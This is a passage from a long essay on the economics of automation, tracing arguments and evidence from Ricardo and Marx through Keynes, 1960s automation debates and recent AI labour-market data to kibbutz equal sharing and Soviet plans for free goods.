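In the year the machine is built, the workers produce only half the usual necessities, worth £7,500. The owner takes his £2,000 profit from that and has £5,500 left for next year's wages. He is as rich as before, because he also has a machine worth £7,500. But if a worker costs £25 a year, he can now employ 220 people instead of 520. The other 300 have no work, and the goods that used to support them are no longer produced. As long as the machine keeps his profit at £2,000, he has no reason to mind that total output has halved.

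Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought inventors usually introduced it gradually, with newly saved capital, so owners did not have to take money from wages. Cheaper goods would also help owners save more and eventually hire more people. If Britain rejected machines, he thought, capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. The dates fit, and Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, but they acknowledge that nobody has found the moment when he changed it. His example also describes the weavers badly, because it requires total output to fall, and cotton output was rising rapidly. Weavers lost because they were competing with one another and then with a cheaper way of doing their job. Ricardo came closer to the modern worry in an 1821 letter, where he remarked that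 if machinery could do all the work labour did, there would be no demand for labour.

### Marx on displaced workers

Many economists continued to believe that a machine that put people out of work also freed enough capital to employ them again. Marx attacked this "theory of compensation" in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), using the example of a carpet factory. The owner employs 100 people at £30 a year each. He dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 in wages on machinery. According to the theory, that £1,500 is now free to employ them elsewhere, but the owner has already spent it on the machinery.

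If the machine costs only £1,000, he has £500 left over, enough to pay about 16 workers at most, and fewer if they need tools and materials. Building the machine creates jobs too, but part of its price covers materials and the machine-maker's profit, and the factory won't need another until it wears out. Meanwhile, the dismissed workers stop buying £1,500 worth of food and clothing. Unless someone else buys those goods, the people who make them may lose their jobs too.

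Marx accepted that displaced workers might find new jobs and that machinery could increase employment in other industries, as cheap yarn had done for weavers. But he argued that the new jobs depended on additional capital, which might arrive late or be used to employ other people. A carpet-maker trained to do one task would have little to offer another trade, and younger workers would take many of the openings.

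Nassau Senior, one of Marx's targets, had been more careful than Marx allowed. His *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) recognised two cases in which machinery could lower general wages. The first was much like Ricardo's, in which labour goes into making machines instead of goods. Marx was also too gloomy about the new industries. He counted only 94,145 people in gas, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways in England and Wales in 1861, against 1.2 million servants, and mockingly called the result splendid. By then real wages had been rising for two decades, partly because of additional capital of the kind he described.

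Marx's more lasting argument is that after the machine arrives, society has at least as many necessities as before, including enough for the people the machine displaced. They go hungry because they have lost the wage that gave them a claim on those goods. In Ricardo's example, by contrast, there is less to eat, so sharing the goods differently would not be enough.

### Why wages later rose with output

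Acemoglu and Johnson think workers share in the gains from technology when employers need them for new tasks and they have the power to bargain. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and a mill makes the same amount with two. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 50, but the mill has no use for the other eight. Their pay will recover only if the mill expands enough to need them or other employers want their labour. In the second half of the nineteenth century, railways and heavy industry created jobs in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. Some of this began earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest. Crafts reports that the lower middle class, which included many people in the new occupations, grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846.

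Allen attributes the rise in wages mainly to capital accumulation, and his model does not include unions or voters. His explanation overlaps with the one based on new occupations, because a railway is a large investment that also creates them. Allen also considers cheap American grain, which lowered food prices after 1870, but thinks wages would have risen without it.

The timing favours Allen's account of how the rise began. Wages were growing by the 1840s, but few working men could vote before the Reform Act of 1867, and unions were not legally secure until 1871. *The jobs apocalypse*, a 2026 article sceptical of predictions of mass unemployment from AI, adds that riots were less frequent in the early 1800s than later in the century, when wages were growing strongly. It also argues that the Chartists, who campaigned for votes for working men, gained ground only once wages were rising. Parliament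 rejected all three of their great petitions, so the rise can hardly have come from the Chartists winning the vote.

Institutions may still have been important later. Allen's model assumes that employers pay workers what an additional worker adds to output, so it gives unions no role in setting wages. The model also fits the division of income less well after 1860, when unions and working-class voters became stronger. Allen attributes the larger errors to foreign trade and investment, and he may be right. But real wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year between 1860 and 1900, while output per worker grew by 1.03 per cent, and bargaining could account for some of the difference. The most likely explanation is that investment and new industries started the rise in wages, and that unions and the vote helped workers keep and extend it.

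In Allen's model, investment raised wages because machines needed workers to run them, so each addition to the capital stock made labour more valuable. If machines could run without workers, owners could keep investing without bidding up wages.

Factory law did more to shorten hours and restrict child labour than to raise wages. An act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, and another in 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. Mills could rarely run without these workers, so many men's working days became shorter too.

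## Keynes's fifteen-hour week and automation since 1930

Working hours in Britain kept falling after the Victorian factory acts, to an average of about 46.5 a week by 1930. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1883–1946) predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. People would still want something to do, so they could share the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week".

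Keynes was writing at the start of the Great Depression, but he based his forecast on compound growth. If capital grew by 2 per cent a year, the world would have over seven times as much after a century. He also thought technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year, even in Europe. His forecast assumed no important wars and no important growth in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and world population has roughly quadrupled since 1930.

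Keynes divided needs into absolute and relative. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and he thought rich countries might soon satisfy these. Relative needs come from wanting to be above other people and may have no limit. In the terms used earlier, he was predicting sufficient plenty. Like Marx, he thought a society could then drop rules of distribution that it had kept only because they encouraged people to build up wealth. But he expected this to happen gradually under capitalism, as more and more people stopped having to worry about money.

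### The forecast against the figures

| | 1930 | Keynes, for 2030 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, Britain (1930 = 1) | 1 | 4 to 8 | about 4.5 |
| Income per person, United States (1930 = 1) | 1 | 4 to 8 | about 7 |
| Average weekly hours, Britain | 46.5 | 15 | about 32 |

Keynes's income forecast has held up well. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, judged that rich countries were on track to reach or exceed it by 2030, despite the war. Keynes's forecast for working hours has not held up, although he offered the fifteen-hour week more as a way of sharing work than as a precise prediction.

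The two forecasts were also much harder to meet together. British income per person has risen about 4.5 times while the working week has shortened by almost a third, so an hour of work produces six to seven times as much as in 1930. If Britons now cut their week to 15 hours at the same output per hour, their average income would be about 2.1 times the 1930 level, roughly what it was in the 1970s. Output per hour would have had to rise more than twelvefold for them to reach even the bottom of Keynes's range on 15 hours a week.

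Weekly hours also leave out much of the free time people have gained, because people now live longer and spend many more years in retirement. AIER, an American free-market think tank, calculates that Keynes's forecast implied 48 per cent more leisure each week, about twice the actual increase. Crafts (2022), in *The 15‐Hour Week*, calculates that a person in Britain in 2011 could expect 58 per cent more lifetime hours of leisure and home production than one in 1931, a bigger gain than Keynes's forecast implied. Not all of this time is free, since home production includes cooking, cleaning and childcare. A man of 20 could expect to spend 49 per cent of his remaining waking hours at work in 1881, and 20 per cent in 2011.

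### Why hours fell so much less

One explanation is that people wanted more things. Few households today would accept the average living standard of the 1970s in exchange for a fifteen-hour week. Some of what they would lose meets real needs, such as medicines that did not exist in 1930, so the standard for "enough" has risen along with output. Relative needs also matter. A couple who halved their hours would have less money to bid for a home near good schools, while their neighbours could still bid as much as before. Both households might prefer shorter hours, but neither can afford to cut them unless the other does too.

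Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) attributes the persistence of long working hours to unequal gains instead. Average income rose as Keynes expected, but the income of a typical American family rose much more slowly, so most families never became rich enough to work much less. This explanation fits the decades since about 1980 better than the ones before. Between 1945 and the early 1970s, typical American incomes grew about as fast as the average, yet the standard full-time week stayed near 40 hours.

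Inequality can also keep well-paid people at work. When hourly pay rises, a worker can afford more time off, but each hour off gives up more income. The economist Richard Freeman, in a chapter of Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes*, points to the long hours of highly paid Americans. Where a promotion brings a large rise in pay, working longer than one's colleagues can be worthwhile even for someone already comfortable.

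Work has other rewards, including company, status and a sense of being useful. Keynes expected this, writing that "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented", and he worried that ordinary people would find leisure hard to fill. Crafts finds that retirement contributes to high life satisfaction among the elderly, which suggests that Keynes worried too much. He also finds that saving for retirement is one reason people work more than 15 hours a week when they are younger.

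None of this explains why working hours differ so much between equally modern countries. According to the OECD, the average German worked 1,343 hours in 2023 and the average American 1,799, a gap of more than eleven 40-hour weeks. Germany has more part-time workers, longer holidays and stronger unions. Rising wants probably explain most of the general preference for income over free time, but how much choice people get depends on laws and bargaining, and few employees can get a fifteen-hour week just by asking.

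### The automation alarm of the 1960s

Keynes also popularised the term "technological unemployment" for the unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* distinguishes it from the unemployment that slumps cause, which governments can reduce by getting people to spend more. In the 1960s Americans argued about which kind of unemployment they had.

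In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that such machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour. But since most people could buy goods only if they had jobs, it warned, displaced workers would be unable to buy what the machines could make, and factories would stand idle while people went without.

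The committee concluded that the country should break the link between jobs and income, and give every individual and family an adequate income as a right. Marx had likewise argued that displaced workers went hungry because they had no wages. But the committee wanted to change the distribution of income without first changing who owned the machines. For the transition, it also proposed large programmes of education, public works and housing.

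Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress the same year. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. In their 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, they accepted that productivity had grown by about 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, compared with about 2 per cent before the war, but denied that this made mass unemployment inevitable. If output per hour grows by 3 per cent a year and the total hours people want to work grow by 1 per cent, output has to grow by about 4 per cent to keep everyone employed. The commission thought that unemployment had been high because spending had grown too slowly, and that machines mainly determined which workers lost their jobs.

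Events supported the commission. After a large tax cut in 1964, unemployment fell from 5.7 per cent in 1963 to 3.8 per cent in 1966, although spending on the Vietnam War helped. The two groups partly agreed on remedies, since the commission also wanted a floor under family incomes. It also proposed that the government act as employer of last resort, hiring people for useful public services. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, has revived that proposal. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that he wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, and thinks full employment should come before cash payments.

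Extra spending creates jobs only if employers need people to produce the additional goods and services. The commission could take that need for granted in 1966, but the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have since built a model in which it depends on the kind of technology people invent.

### Displacement and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, each done by a machine or a worker. When firms automate a task, they no longer need people for it, which is called the displacement effect. But automation also makes goods cheaper and people richer, so firms may want more workers for the remaining tasks. Invention can create new tasks that people do better than machines, which brings workers back into production.

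In the simplest version, every task receives an equal share of total spending. The labour share then equals the fraction of tasks that people do, and

average wage = fraction of tasks done by people × output per worker.

Suppose people do 60 tasks out of 100. Firms automate six of them, so the labour share falls from 60 to 54 per cent.

| | Labour share | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
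| Before | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Six tasks automated, small saving | 54% | 105 | 56.7 |
| Six tasks automated, large saving | 54% | 120 | 64.8 |
| Large saving, and six new human tasks replace old machine tasks | 60% | 120 | 72 |

Wages rise only if automation increases output per worker by more than about 11 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough to replace people but saves firms little. A self-checkout till may be an example, since the customer does much of the cashier's old work. On this account, a highly productive machine can be better for wages than a mediocre one. But if firms kept automating and no new human tasks appeared, labour's share of income would keep shrinking. A later section covers the limit of this process.

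In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how displacement by automation and the creation of new tasks affected the demand for labour in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced demand by 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent, almost offsetting the loss. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70 per cent a year, while new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent. Nobody counts tasks directly, so they inferred these figures from changes in the labour share within industries. The estimates could therefore include the effects of other causes, such as weaker unions.

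### What robots did, and where new jobs came from

For *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 US local labour markets, mainly between 1990 and 2007. They lacked good data on where firms had installed industrial robots, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries. An area with many car factories scored high because carmakers use many robots. They measured the spread of robots in the same industries in five European countries to avoid confusing the effect of robots with the effect of problems in particular American industries.

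One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's people in work by 0.39 percentage points, and wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with less exposed areas. After allowing for the fact that robots also make goods cheaper for people elsewhere, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate national losses of 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42 per cent of wages. The country added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the whole period, so the damage was small nationally, though serious in some towns.

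The comparison between areas is persuasive, but the national figures depend more on the model. The outcome was different in Germany, which has far more robots per worker. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that robots destroyed manufacturing jobs there, but new service jobs offset the losses. Many manufacturing workers stayed employed by moving to different work in the same firm, and young people started their careers elsewhere.

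In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and three co-authors looked for the new tasks directly by comparing editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles from 1940 to 2018. The Bureau's clerks use the index to classify people's answers, and the Bureau adds new titles as they appear, such as "mental-health counselor" and "wind turbine technician". Autor and his co-authors estimate that about 60 per cent of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

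They then matched the text of patents to occupations. Inventions that resembled the tasks workers already did might replace those workers, while inventions that resembled what an occupation produced might make its workers more useful. New job titles appeared more often in occupations with many inventions of the second kind, and inventions of the first kind reduced employment. Since 1980, automation has cut demand for labour more strongly than before, and inventions of the second kind have not made up for it. New work has also moved away from middle-paid factory and office jobs, towards well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

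A new job title can describe an old job, so the 60 per cent figure may overstate how much work is new. It is also an average over 78 years, and new work such as wind turbine maintenance came too late for a typist who lost her job in 1985.

### The labour share and how to measure it

For most of the twentieth century, economists treated the labour share as almost constant. In the official US series for businesses outside farming, it stayed close to 64 per cent for decades, then fell after 2000, reaching 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found downward trends in 42 of 59 countries and attributed about half of the fall to cheaper investment goods, including computers.

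Much of the dispute is about what counts as pay. If a self-employed plumber earns $80,000, part of that pays for her labour and part for her van and tools, and statisticians have to estimate the split. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) that about a third of the fall in labour's share up to then came from how official statisticians made this estimate.

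Software causes a similar difficulty. National accounts once treated a firm's spending on software as an ordinary cost, but now treat it as investment, which adds to measured capital income. Dongya Koh and colleagues argued in 2020 that this change, along with similar changes for research and artistic works, explains the whole decline in labor's share of American income. That doesn't seem to be enough reason to dismiss the decline, since firms do own their software and earn income from it.

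Matthew Rognlie showed in 2015 that, after subtracting wear and tear on buildings and equipment, the long-run rise in capital's share of income in rich countries came mostly from housing. That income goes largely to owners of scarce homes and land, so it is closer to the scarcity rents described earlier than to the profits of robot owners. The American labour share has probably fallen since 2000, though by less than in the official series, and automation is one of several likely causes.

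### AI and jobs in 2026

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, reported in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. Irwin and Brown explain that the expected figure, about 33.4 million, assumes employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The actual figure is about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the shortfall is mostly due to hires that employers never made.

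This method cannot identify what caused the gap it measures. The researchers acknowledge that interest rates rose and that firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. Their figures on job advertisements relate more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the wider economy. But technology firms, which are among the heaviest users of AI, also did much of the excess hiring, so the lower share may partly reflect the end of that hiring.

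Other studies find the same pattern among young people. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the new research strengthens the case that AI is responsible, but does not rule out the correction in tech hiring as a cause. For the economy as a whole, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find small and mixed effects on jobs and expect most of the transition to come later.

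Call centres are a narrower test, because chatbots do much the same work as call-centre staff. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, then stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of other changes particular to call centres, such as better websites or customers who prefer not to phone.

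The losses are also uneven. In the Philippines, contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reports that Jamaica's outsourcing sector has lost a third of its jobs in two years. But the head of the sector's industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers. Firms may be moving jobs to cheaper countries while they automate.

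In one customer support experiment, AI assistance raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15 per cent. A centre with 100 workers and a fixed number of calls would then need only 87. If lower prices brought in 15 per cent more calls, it would still need all 100. The Straits Times points out that a growing industry can still have lost jobs to AI, because it might have grown faster without it. Revelio Labs finds that half of the workers who leave call centres in middle-income countries for another job go to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay, and only 10.8 per cent reach technical and similar roles that pay more.

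If AI were already bringing abundance, it should also appear in productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, estimates that building data centres has raised US output by 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. These figures measure spending on AI and exclude any gains in workers' productivity from using it, which he calls "debatable and not large".

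In July he made a rough estimate that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019, according to Feng Difan's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Productivity grew by 2.1 per cent a year over that period, or about 14 per cent altogether, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the growth. Carollo and colleagues likewise think the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread.

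Furman is still fairly optimistic. He thinks only about a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI well, while most have yet to use it on a large scale and some have become less productive as they learn. He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year, far below the 10 per cent some people in Silicon Valley hope for. At 2.5 per cent, output per hour would double in about 28 years instead of 47, but it would grow more slowly than it did in the two decades before the 1966 commission reported.

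## The kibbutz: equal sharing among volunteers

When Keynes wrote in 1930, some Jewish settlers in Palestine were already working without wages in kibbutzim, communities whose members owned everything in common and shared the proceeds equally. Settlers founded the first, Degania, in 1910, and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. Many of the settlers were young socialists from Eastern Europe. In *The Limits of Equality* (2007), the economist Ran Abramitzky connects their rule of equal sharing with Marx's slogan. Membership was voluntary and anyone could leave, so the history of the kibbutz shows how far people will share by choice.

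### Life in a classic kibbutz

A work organiser assigned jobs. The factory manager and the dishwasher received the same, and members who worked outside handed over their whole salaries. Everyone ate in a common dining hall, and medical care, schooling and support in old age were free. At first the kibbutz handed out clothes and furniture directly, but by the end of the 1920s it gave each member a budget for each category of goods, such as clothing, and let them choose. Children lived together in separate houses and saw their parents for a few hours a day.

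The kibbutz combined equality with distribution by need. A sick member received more medical care than a healthy one, and a family with three children received more schooling than a childless couple, but personal budgets were equal. Kibbutzim built up a large industrial base in the 1950s and 1960s, and for many years their members lived better than the average Israeli, so they were not sharing poverty.

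The kibbutz population grew from about 69,000 in the early 1950s to about 125,000 around 1990, then fell to 115,000 by 2000. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism*, count 265 kibbutzim with 200,000 members in 2023. That total probably includes many residents of the new neighbourhoods that kibbutzim have built for non-members, so it is not clear evidence of a recovery. Most kibbutzim have also stopped sharing equally.

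### Three reasons why equal sharing should fail

In a kibbutz of 400 members, about the average size, someone who works an extra hour and produces 40 shekels' worth of milk receives a tenth of a shekel for it. Economists would therefore expect members to shirk, the most productive to leave for places where they could keep what they earned, and the least productive to apply to join. Abramitzky asks how kibbutzim lasted for most of a century despite these incentives.

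Part of his answer is that shirking was hard to hide. Members worked beside their neighbours, often at tasks such as picking oranges, where anyone could count the bags. Gossip put pressure on those who shirked. A veteran of Degania remembered one such man. Nobody spoke to him about it, but the atmosphere at dinner was so bad that he left the next morning. Members who worked well could hope for a turn in a leading post.

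Common property discouraged people from leaving. Members who left received only modest sums and gave up their share of the houses, factories and swimming pools. They had no savings and no inheritance to expect from their parents. Kibbutzim also limited the skills that members could sell elsewhere. For many years they did not allow members to go to college, and when they relaxed the rule in the 1970s they favoured subjects such as agronomy and refused to let members study law.

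Applicants had to live in the kibbutz for a year or two before members voted on whether to accept them. From the mid-1980s a central organisation also screened them and rejected people with especially little education or skill, who were often those who would have gained most from sharing. The Forward's *Why The Idea Of An Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always A Myth* objects that kibbutzim excluded Jews who were unskilled or not Ashkenazi (of central or eastern European descent).

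In return for these restrictions, members got insurance they could hardly have bought anywhere else. In the early days, malaria could keep half of a kibbutz's workers in bed on a given day. The founders were young, had similar training and did not yet know who would turn out to be strong, clever or ill, so each had a selfish reason to agree to share. The difficulty came later, when those who turned out to be strong, clever and healthy had less reason to share.

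### How much common wealth it takes

Abramitzky puts this difficulty into a simple model, which leaves shirking aside. Half of the members turn out to be able to earn a high income, *H*, and half a low one, *L*. Each also benefits from common assets worth *K* per member, which nobody can take away on leaving. An equal share is then (*H* + *L*)/2 + *K*. High earners stay if this is at least as much as the *H* they could earn outside, which means that

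*K* ≥ (*H* − *L*)/2.

If high earners can make 120 and low earners 80, the kibbutz needs common assets of at least 20 per member.

| Common assets per member | Equal share | High earner's pay outside | Do high earners stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 120 | No |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | Only just |
| 30 | 130 | 120 | Yes |

In the first row, the kibbutz can keep its high earners only by paying them 120 each, which leaves 100 for each low earner. The shares are unequal, but the low earners still get 20 more than they would outside.

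In this model, growth that raises all incomes and assets in proportion does not make equal sharing easier. If every figure doubles, a kibbutz that had common assets of 20 now has 40, but its high earners can make 240 outside instead of 120 and are as close to leaving as before. Equal sharing becomes easier only if common wealth grows faster than the gap between high and low pay. Marx had reason to connect sharing with wealth, but on this account a society could become many times richer without sharing becoming any easier, if the new wealth was private.

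### What happened after the debt crisis

In the years before 1985, kibbutzim borrowed heavily to enlarge their homes and factories, while high inflation made loans easy to repay. Then the government brought inflation down with very high interest rates, and lenders linked the loans to prices. How much a kibbutz owed depended largely on when it had borrowed and how its investments had turned out. Kibbutzim had always guaranteed one another's debts, but a new regulation ended these guarantees, leaving some kibbutzim much poorer than others.

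The crisis was close to an experiment, because it suddenly left communities that had lived by the same rules with different amounts of wealth. Abramitzky compared 184 of them after many had begun to pay members unequally, ranking each on a four-point scale from full equality to a "safety net", under which members kept much of their own earnings. An increase in wealth of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) raised the chance that a kibbutz had kept full equality from about 14 to 26 per cent. The wealthier kibbutzim had also lost fewer members during the earlier period when all of them shared equally.

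Abramitzky and colleagues found hardly any connection between how badly the crisis hit a kibbutz and several signs of its members' earlier commitment, including how they had voted before the crisis and how long they had kept the separate children's houses. This makes the comparison more convincing, because it suggests that the less committed kibbutzim had not simply managed their money worse.

Abramitzky studied who left kibbutzim using census records from 1983 and 1995 that Israel's statistical office had linked for the same people. Of 1,577 kibbutz residents aged 21 to 54 in 1983, 343 had left by 1995. People with at least a high-school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave. People in highly skilled occupations were over 8 points more likely to leave, and people in low-skilled ones over 9 points less likely. The pattern was stronger in kibbutzim than in other rural areas,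 which educated people also tend to leave.

Only 90 of the 16,789 outsiders in the data joined a kibbutz, and before joining they had earned about a fifth less than those who stayed out. Kibbutzim screened applicants, so the applicants as a group had probably earned even less.

### When pay became unequal

From the late 1990s, most kibbutzim began to pay members roughly what similar workers earned outside, minus a tax that supported older and low-paid members. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalist Kibbutz or from Marx to Rawls* (2011) puts the effective tax on an additional shekel of earnings at about 20 to 50 per cent after the reform, down from 100 per cent under equal sharing.

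In one kibbutz, every working member had received 8,661 shekels a month. After the reform, according to the supplement to Abramitzky and Lavy (2014), members with a high-school education or less averaged 7,980, and those with a master's degree 10,060. Young people therefore had a new financial reason to study. *How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies*, the 2014 study, compared students in kibbutzim that reformed early with those in kibbutzim that reformed later. Students in the early group invested more in high school and eventually in further study, mainly where the change in pay was large. In Abramitzky and Lavy's working paper, the share completing high school rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the response was stronger among boys and among students whose parents had less education.

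So pay did affect schooling, but equal sharing had not produced an uneducated population. Kibbutz members had averaged more years of school than other Ashkenazi Jews in Israel since at least 1961, though they were somewhat less likely to have a degree. People also study because they enjoy it or want to keep the option of leaving.

The evidence on work is also mixed. In four censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Israeli Jews, which is evidence against widespread shirking. But neighbours can check hours more easily than effort. In later surveys, members of kibbutzim that still shared equally rated their community's work ethic lower than members of reformed kibbutzim did, even when the kibbutzim were about equally wealthy. They rated its social atmosphere higher. Abramitzky and colleagues find that work ethic ratings rose steeply after a kibbutz introduced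 unequal pay.

These ratings are opinions about other people, so the reform may have reduced suspicion as much as idleness. One member recalled that under the old system "each member thought he was doing all the work". After the reform, members' support for equality and common ownership fell, but their support for mutual guarantee, the promise to look after anyone in need, rose.

### Belief and small numbers

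Many sociologists have explained the kibbutz by its members' socialist beliefs, and its decline by the fading of those beliefs. Unlike their parents, members born in a kibbutz had not chosen the life, and each generation was less committed than the last. In *The Limits of the Commune*, a review of Abramitzky's *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), Nye (2020) attributes the early success of the kibbutz to ideology and the unusual circumstances of Israel's founding, combined with sensible rules on behaviour and entry.

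Abramitzky compared how well wealth and belief explain differences in equality between kibbutzim, measuring belief by votes for socialist parties and membership of the more left-wing kibbutz federation. Wealth alone accounts for 14 per cent of the differences, belief alone for 6 per cent, and the two together for 17 per cent, which leaves more than four-fifths unexplained. He concludes that economic forces mattered more. But votes are a crude measure of willingness to share with neighbours, and crude measures tend to make a cause look weaker than it is.

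His later work with colleagues also makes the two causes harder to separate. In the worst-hit kibbutzim, the crisis cut the vote for left-wing parties by about 5 or 6 percentage points, from around 90 per cent, and the effect lasted more than twenty years. Losing money may therefore have ended equal sharing partly by changing members' beliefs.

Abramitzky finds that smaller kibbutzim were no more likely to stay equal than larger ones. But even the largest had little more than 1,000 members, so the comparison cannot show whether equal sharing would work among ten million strangers. His explanation of why people worked depends on their knowing one another.

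Belief seems to better explain why the founders shared and why members worked long hours for no personal gain, while incentives better explain who left and why the poorer kibbutzim gave up equality first. A country copying the kibbutz would have neither the founders' commitment nor a common dining hall, so it would need another way to solve the incentive problems.

### If the machines did the work

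Automation would almost completely solve the problem of shirking. If output no longer depended on members' effort, someone who stayed in bed would not reduce what the others received. The community could also stop monitoring its members, and Abramitzky suspects that the lack of privacy is one reason so few Israelis ever wanted to live on a kibbutz. Shirking would matter only for the things members still had to do for one another, such as sitting with the dying or reading the accounts before a meeting.

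The loss of the most productive members would also end, though it might get worse first. Under full automation nobody could earn a wage outside, so *H* and *L* would both be zero and any amount of common wealth would keep people from leaving. Before then, machines might raise the pay of a few skilled people while replacing the rest, which would widen the gap that the common assets have to cover. Kibbutzim faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when Israel's high-tech boom raised what their most skilled members could earn in the cities. People who owned machines would also have a reason to stay out of any scheme that required them to hand over their property, just as skilled people had a reason to leave the kibbutz.

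Deciding whom to admit would become harder. With no wages anywhere, applicants would no longer differ in what they could produce, so screening for skill would be pointless, but everyone without property would want to join. Suppose the machines of a 400-member kibbutz bring in 12 million shekels a year, or 30,000 per member. If the kibbutz admits another 100 people and the machines' income stays the same, each share falls to 24,000. Newcomers to the old kibbutz at least contributed labor, whereas now every admission would leave existing members with less. A country living off publicly owned machines would have the same reason to restrict immigration.

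Someone would also have to manage the common assets. The debt crisis came partly from bad financial decisions that a few officers made for everyone, and trust in kibbutz leaders fell most where the crisis was worst. Trust recovered after the banks and the government agreed to write off part of the debt. Throughout the crisis and recovery, a member who had lost faith in the managers could move to a city and find a job. If machines had made her work worthless there too, she could not afford to leave, and her vote would be her only influence over the people running the machines.

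## Soviet and Chinese plans for free goods, and whether AI could plan an economy

In October 1961 the Communist Party of the Soviet Union adopted a programme promising that the country would build communism "in the main" by 1980 and come close to distributing goods by need. The programme covered about 220 million people, most of whom could not leave the country, whereas a kibbutz had at most a thousand or so members, all free to leave.

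The party followed Marx in putting abundance before distribution by need. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the congress that communism was a bowl that "must always be full", and that letting people take from it according to their needs before it was full would be a fatal error. People also had to start wanting to work. Until then, pay for work would remain their main source of income.

### Communism by 1980

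Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger's *Building communism by numbers* traces the idea back before Khrushchev, to drafts that party officials wrote under Stalin. One from 1938 would have made bread free first, then vegetables, dairy products and meat, and eventually clothes and shoes. When a member of the 1947 drafting group wanted to put education, health and leisure first, the chief planner, Nikolai Voznesensky, asked, "first cinemas and sanatoriums, and then bread?"

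The 1961 timetable had two stages. By 1970 the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per person and cut the working week to 35 hours. By 1980 families would pay nothing for:

- rent and basic household services;
- public transport;
- midday meals at work;
- medicines and stays in sanatoria, in addition to medical treatment, which was already free.

The state would also cover 75 to 80 per cent of the cost of raising children. Khrushchev expected public spending of this kind to grow more than tenfold and provide about half of people's total income, so even under the party's plan, distribution by need would be only about half complete in 1980.

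The targets for output were just as precise. The last column of the table gives official Soviet figures.

| | 1960 | Target for 1980 | Result in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (million tonnes) | 65 | 250 | 148 |
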